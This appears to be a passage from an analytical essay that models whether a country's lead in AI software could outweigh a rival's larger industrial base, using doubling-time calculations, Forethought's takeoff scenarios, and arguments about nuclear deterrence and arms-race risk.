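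America's lead in control software is therefore probably less secure than its lead in language models, and could disappear if real-world data matters more than the quality of the underlying model. If simulation can replace most of that data, the United States should stay ahead, because simulation needs chips and China is short of them.

American developers can work with foreign manufacturers instead of waiting for American factories. The Mercedes-Benz trial paired American software with a German manufacturer, much as Davidson predicted for the first self-replicating robots. Germany and Japan have the robot and precision machine tool makers that the United States lacks.

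But a converted car plant would take one to two years to reach full output. If Chinese control software stayed only a few months behind, it would match today's best American software long before then. The American lead would matter in the factories only if it lasted at least as long as the conversion, or if the software were good enough to make the conversion much quicker.

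## Where the advantage passes from the software leader to the manufacturer

We can compare a software lead with a larger industrial base by counting doublings. On present estimates, American industry would have to double in less than six months for the American lead in AI to outweigh China's factories. That is much faster than automated industry would probably grow at first.

### A model with three numbers

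The following model is an illustration, not any researcher's forecast. It uses three numbers:

- L is how many months earlier the software leader starts automated growth, in which AI and robots build more robots and factories.
- R is how many times larger the rival's industry is.
- D is how many months automated industry takes to double in either country.

By the time the rival starts, the leader's industry has doubled L ÷ D times. The rival's larger base is worth log₂(R) doublings, which is one if R is 2 and two if R is 4. The leader is therefore ahead if:

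L > D × log₂(R)

Both countries then grow at the same rate, so whichever is ahead when the rival starts will stay ahead. The table shows how many months of lead the software leader needs.

| Rival's industry | Doubles every month | Doubles every 12 months | Doubles every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as large | 1 | 12 | 24 |
| 5 times as large | 2.3 | 28 | 56 |

The real American software lead is probably about six months at most. China makes about twice as many goods as the United States and has about four times its capacity to make machine tools. American industry would have to double in six months to close the first gap within that lead, and double every three months to close the second. If it doubled once a year, it would grow by only 41% in six months.

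Binder similarly calculates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. He also estimates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would double every 20 months. A two-year lead would then multiply production by 2.3, still enough to beat a rival with twice the industry but not one with four times as much.

*The AI industrial explosion part 3* gives a faster estimate, with a doubling time of four to eight months once firms adapt their methods to robots. At that rate, a six-month lead would roughly cancel out a rival's twofold advantage. But this is the fastest growth an economy could sustain after building up its machine-making industries, and the first doubling would take years.

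L measures the lead in starting automated growth, which may not belong to the country with the better AI. If the United States got the necessary AI six months before China but took nine months longer to get permits and convert its factories, it would start three months after China. At a doubling time of one month, that delay would put it behind by a factor of eight. Very fast industrial growth therefore helps the software leader only if that country can also build promptly.

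R depends on which input is scarce. If a chip shortage limits how many robots a country can run, R is about one-seventh, because the United States has about seven times as many AI chips as China. The United States could then start almost three doublings late and still be level with China.

### A rival that starts with weaker AI

The basic model assumes that the rival's industry stands still until its AI is good enough. In practice, Chinese factories would start automating with whatever Chinese models could do. Suppose the leader's industry doubles every 12 months and the rival's grows more slowly until its AI catches up. The leader now needs a longer lead, in months:

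| Rival's doubling time before it catches up | Rival 2 times as large | Rival 5 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 12 | 28 |
| 24 months | 24 | 56 |
| 18 months | 36 | 84 |
| 15 months | 60 | 139 |

If the rival's weaker AI lets its industry grow even slowly, doubling every 18 months, the leader needs a lead three times as long as in the basic model.

Weaker AI might not slow China's industrial growth much. Binder's one-year doubling time requires only AI that can do human work. Once Chinese models reach that level, better American models would speed up American industry only by finding better methods than people use now. They might find many, but the gap in growth between the two countries would probably be much smaller than the gap in AI ability.

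A lasting difference in growth rates would matter more than a short head start. If the leader's industry kept doubling every 12 months and the rival's every 18, the leader would overtake a rival twice its size after three years, even without a head start. But if China reinvested more and doubled every ten months while the United States doubled every 12, an American lead of one doubling would disappear in five years.

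### When larger economies grow faster

So far, the size of a country's industry has had no effect on its growth rate. In his essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, published by Forethought, Davidson considers a case in which it does. He calls this the superexponential growth argument. Once AI and robots can replace workers, an economy can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output, and growth gets faster and faster. His graphs use this equation:

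Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The equation describes hyperbolic growth, in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Output in the formula reaches infinity on a definite date, though a real economy would run into physical limits first.

Size matters much more if industry doubles faster as it grows. Suppose China has twice as much industry as the United States and its first doubling takes 12 months. America's first doubling would take 24 months, so it would need a two-year lead to draw level, compared with one year if both countries' industry doubled every 12 months. If America had a fifth of China's industry, it would need a lead of eight years instead of 28 months.

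The gap also widens over time. If both countries started on the same day, China would have five times as much industry as the United States after 18 months and 13 times as much after 22 months. With ordinary exponential growth, China would still have twice as much at both points.

A footnote to the Forethought essay explains the effect in terms of time. If one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3% a year, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. It stays 14 years ahead as growth speeds up. When output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, so the larger economy is 128 times the size of the smaller one.

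By the same calculation, an economy with twice the output is 23 years ahead, which makes a six-month lead in AI look trivial. But which country is ahead depends on the measure. The essay puts the United States at about 25% of world GDP and China at about 20%, so America is seven years ahead by GDP. China is ahead in manufacturing, which is probably the better measure for the industrial phase, because building robots takes factories and GDP also counts services such as legal work and hospital care.

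It is also doubtful that a country's growth would depend on its own size. In Binder's calculation, small and large economies with the same methods double equally fast. A larger economy might learn more because it builds more robots and does more research, but other countries can copy what it learns. Davidson thinks this copying is the most convincing objection to his argument. The equation therefore describes a country well only if that country can keep its discoveries to itself.

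### Which countries count as one side

Countries also trade, so the relevant economy may be a group of countries. If the United States, with 25% of world output, tried to grow without trading partners, the countries producing the other 75% could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing everyone else.

Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, America's share would rise to 72%, and the same growth would raise China's to two-thirds. The comparison is generous, because Britain's rise took generations and other countries had time to copy its machines. America and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they wouldn't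 need such a large gain.

The next table applies the basic model to different groupings, using the World Bank's manufacturing figures and a doubling time of one year.

| Side with the better AI | Other side | R | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | 1.6 | 9 months |
| United States | Rest of the world | 4.9 | 27 months |
| United States, eurozone and Japan | China | 0.8 | None; could start 5 months late |
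| United States, eurozone and Japan | Rest of the world | 1.7 | 9 months |

Allies would help the United States more than any likely improvement in its software lead. With the eurozone and Japan on its side, it would need no lead over China, but only if it shared its AI with them. If China in turn attracted every other manufacturing country, the American bloc would again need a nine-month lead.

A bloc that stops trading with everyone else loses output, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The two sides' relative sizes wouldn't change if both suffered equally. If only one side suffered, it would lose 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months of growth when industry doubles every year but only seven weeks when it doubles every month. So the faster industry grows, the less time a bloc needs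 to make up the loss from separating. A country could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get better terms of trade.

Davidson raises another problem for blocs. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to their 25 former allies. Members who foresee this may refuse to form the bloc. He thinks a bloc might still form, since a shared belief such as democracy could hold it together, and a single country's government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

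### One company against the world

The model also fits Davidson's example of a company that has nine months to turn $1 trillion of capital into more than the rest of the world's $400 trillion. To stay ahead for that long, the company would need to start with a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research first and then buying most of the world's AI chips.

In the model, R is 400 and L is nine months. Overtaking the rest of the world takes 8.6 doublings, so the doubling time, D, has to be just over one month. That matches Davidson's figure of one doubling a month.

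Davidson originally argued that the company had to finish before others developed AGI. Otherwise the rest of the world, with more capital, would build more machines in its next doubling than the company had ever built. It would learn more from building them, so it would be growing faster as well as being larger. In a discussion of the Forethought essay, he decided that this argument gave too little weight to intelligence, because a much smarter AI might learn more from each machine. The company would therefore keep its advantage until rivals matched its AI at the end of the software explosion.

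He then sketched an equation for how fast the technology of physical production, A, improves:

growth rate of A = (K^a × C^b)^λ ÷ A^β

K is the physical capital an actor produces and C is its cognitive labour. The exponents a and b add up to one and set how much K and C each matter. As in the equation for software research, λ describes the returns to extra effort and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. An actor with few factories can partly compensate with better AI, but if b is small, it still has to build a lot of machines to learn how to build better ones.

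After trying a simple simulation, Davidson thought the most plausible version had a lead of about six months, $250 billion of starting capital and robots that double every month at first and then faster. If the company's capital kept doubling once a month, it would take almost 11 months to pass $400 trillion. But if the growth rate doubled with every three doublings of capital, it would take about four months.

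The company could succeed on those numbers, but Davidson would still bet against it. The calculation assumes that robots double every month from the start, which would be difficult to achieve, and it leaves out any growth in the rest of the world. Governments would also have strong reasons to intervene before a private company became the world's largest industrial power.

### A large gap for a short time

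Fast software progress alone doesn't determine who wins. Suppose the United States reaches a software explosion six months before China and gains six orders of magnitude of effective compute in that time. If US industry still doubles only once a year, it grows by 41% in those six months, and China still has more factories when its AI catches up.

The United States would have had an enormous advantage in AI, but too briefly to build much with it. The software lead decides the industrial race only if it also makes factories multiply much faster or keeps the rival from catching up.

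Better AI could shorten the doubling time, eventually perhaps to the days or weeks that Forethought thinks possible, but this helps the leader only if it happens while the leader is still ahead. If American AI designs a much better robot factory in the fifth month and China's AI can design the same factory in the eleventh, only the factories the United States builds in those six months count towards its lead.

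Davidson finds it hard to say whether physical capital could double in less than three months soon after a software explosion ends. If it doubled every three months, a six-month lead would make up for China's fourfold advantage in machine tools. He thinks doubling this fast is more likely if the software explosion comes late, because robotics will have had more time to improve. Better robotics would help the leader turn its software into factories, but the delay would also give China more years to add factories and chips.

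The leader could instead try to make its lead last longer. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo argued that whoever gets superintelligence first would look for ways to slow its rivals, by political manoeuvring or new weapons. If industry doubled once a year, delaying China by 12 months would help the United States as much as doubling its own factories. Davidson adds that a country might use a temporary lead to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that took most of the solar system's resources could stay ahead even after others had copied all its technology. It would first need an industry large enough to reach those resources.

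### When the lead shrinks as progress speeds up

Faster industry helps the leader only if the lead doesn't shrink at the same rate. Kokotajlo once overlooked this himself. In 2019 he argued that if AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years would probably be enough to take over the world, because a 30-year lead had been enough since the industrial revolution. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused two kinds of lead. ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of an advantage to dominate the world.)

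A software lead can be measured in time or in the number of ideas that only the leader has. If everyone starts finding ideas ten times faster, a stock of secret ideas that used to put the leader four months ahead puts it only 12 days ahead. To stay four months ahead, the leader needs ten times as many secret ideas.

Kokotajlo compares the race to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each project relies on its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from published work, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in time shrinks sharply.

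The difference is important for the crossover. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and industry doubles every 12 months, so the lead is worth a third of a doubling. Now suppose everything goes ten times faster, including factories:

- If the lead stays at four months, it is worth more than three doublings, and the leader's industry grows tenfold before the rival starts.
- If the lead shrinks to 12 days, it is still worth a third of a doubling, and the leader gains nothing from the extra speed.

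So far, the American lead has behaved more like the first case, because Chinese developers have stayed about the same number of months behind while progress has sped up. But progress has at most about doubled in speed, which is weak evidence about a tenfold acceleration. One commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested that leaks and spying might not speed up as much as research, which would help the leader. Kokotajlo agreed but wasn't sure the effect would be large enough.

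### Gradual, bumpy and rapid takeoffs

Forethought's three scenarios differ in the speed of software progress and industrial growth. In the gradual scenario, both start slowly, and growth becomes very fast only after robots have built many more chip factories. In the bumpy scenario, software improves quickly for a while, but industry is still growing slowly when those gains fade. In the rapid scenario, a much larger software explosion leads directly to fast industrial growth.

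| | Industry doubles in a year or more | Industry doubles in a few months or less |
|---|---|---|
| Software improves slowly | Early gradual scenario: the larger manufacturer gains once it has enough chips | Late gradual scenario: whoever has built the most by then gains, probably the manufacturer |
| Software improves very fast | Bumpy scenario: the software leader gains first, then the manufacturer | Rapid scenario: the software leader gains |

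Early in the gradual scenario, a few months' lead in models matters very little. The United States could still gain for some years from having more chips, since Chinese factories can't use robots without chips to run them. But the scenario lasts long enough for China to build more chip factories, and its industrial base then matters more.

Late in the gradual scenario, industry doubles within months, which mostly magnifies the advantage that one country has already built. In the basic model, growth this fast favours whoever starts first, but by this point both countries have been automating for years, so neither has much of a head start.

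The bumpy scenario has the least certain outcome. The software leader is far ahead for months. If it can use its AI to cripple the manufacturer's AI projects, the contest may end. If it uses those months mainly to sell services and plan factories, the manufacturer catches up in software while industry is still growing slowly. That favors the manufacturer, provided it can get enough chips.

The software leader does best in the rapid scenario, because its lead lasts long enough for industry to double several times. It still needs to control its AI and be able to build quickly. A rival with allies, or one that steals the leading model, could change the result.

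Forethought considers all three scenarios fairly plausible but doesn't say which is most likely. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days. Forethought thinks this is now very unlikely, because chips are limited and training a new model takes about three months. Even with aggressive assumptions, takeoff lasts months, so a rival six months behind would see much of the explosion happen before it had to decide how to respond.

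### How much superiority is enough

At the crossover, the two countries have equal industry. Neither can force the other to do anything. If victory takes S times the rival's industry, the condition becomes:

L > D × log₂(R × S)

If the rival starts with twice as much industry and industry doubles every year, the leader needs a three-year lead to end up with four times the rival's industry. It needs a lead of almost five years to end up with 15 times as much. Even an advantage that large may not be decisive, since America's economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and this doesn't neutralize Russia's nuclear weapons.

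On Forethought's podcast, Davidson and MacAskill suggested that a much smaller advantage might be enough for military dominance, because having twice a rival's GDP could mean being 30 years ahead in technology. Countries have usually taken about 30 years to double their output, partly by inventing better technology. But a country that doubles its output by building more copies of existing factories could make twice as many drones without its technology becoming any more advanced.

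A software leader might be able to use its AI militarily before it had outgrown its rivals. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, even without better robots. The leader could then afford to track a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers with satellites and underwater drones, destroy them in a surprise attack, and shoot down the few missiles that survived.

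His argument depends on what each side must spend to counter the other's weapons. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender spends more than the attacker in every exchange. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defender has the advantage. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and the tenfold reduction he forecasts would only make the two weapons cost the same.

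A tenfold reduction may be optimistic too. Pimpale examines two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half of spending at one and 70% at the other. If AI made all of that work free, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper parts and production. Pimpale expects some of these savings, since a device that helps satellites orient themselves can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. The leader would still need factories and rockets for tens of thousands of interceptors.

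Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment is more sceptical that any country could escape nuclear deterrence. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he and Nikita Lalwani discussed a first strike that destroys 95% of a rival's warheads. If the rival had 600, 30 would survive, and few governments would risk losing 30 cities. Winter-Levy and Lalwani do think a very fast takeoff could be dangerous, because it would give rivals less time to adapt their forces.

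*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether even a large lead in AI would be decisive. A country with very advanced AI might easily defeat one that had only today's models, but not one whose AI was slightly behind. The paper also argues that the most capable governments can steal models despite current security. Theft would reduce L to almost nothing, though the thief would still need chips and skilled people to run and improve the model.

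The model also assumes that the country falling behind stays peaceful. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a state with a decisive advantage could replace today's system of independent states with a hierarchy. That possibility alone could start an intense arms race, because each country has to prepare for the other gaining the advantage first. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that governments would consider sabotage and armed attack to avoid being subjugated.

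Pimpale lists less violent responses for the manufacturer, such as building more nuclear weapons or negotiating limits on satellites, interceptors and military computing. But the leader has little reason to sign a treaty that helps only its rival, and a bigger arsenal is a losing strategy if the leader can counter each new missile for less than the missile costs. Sabotage works only before the leader has trained far superior AI. The most dangerous time could therefore be the first few months of a software explosion, when the leader's AI is pulling ahead but the manufacturer still has more factories to make weapons.
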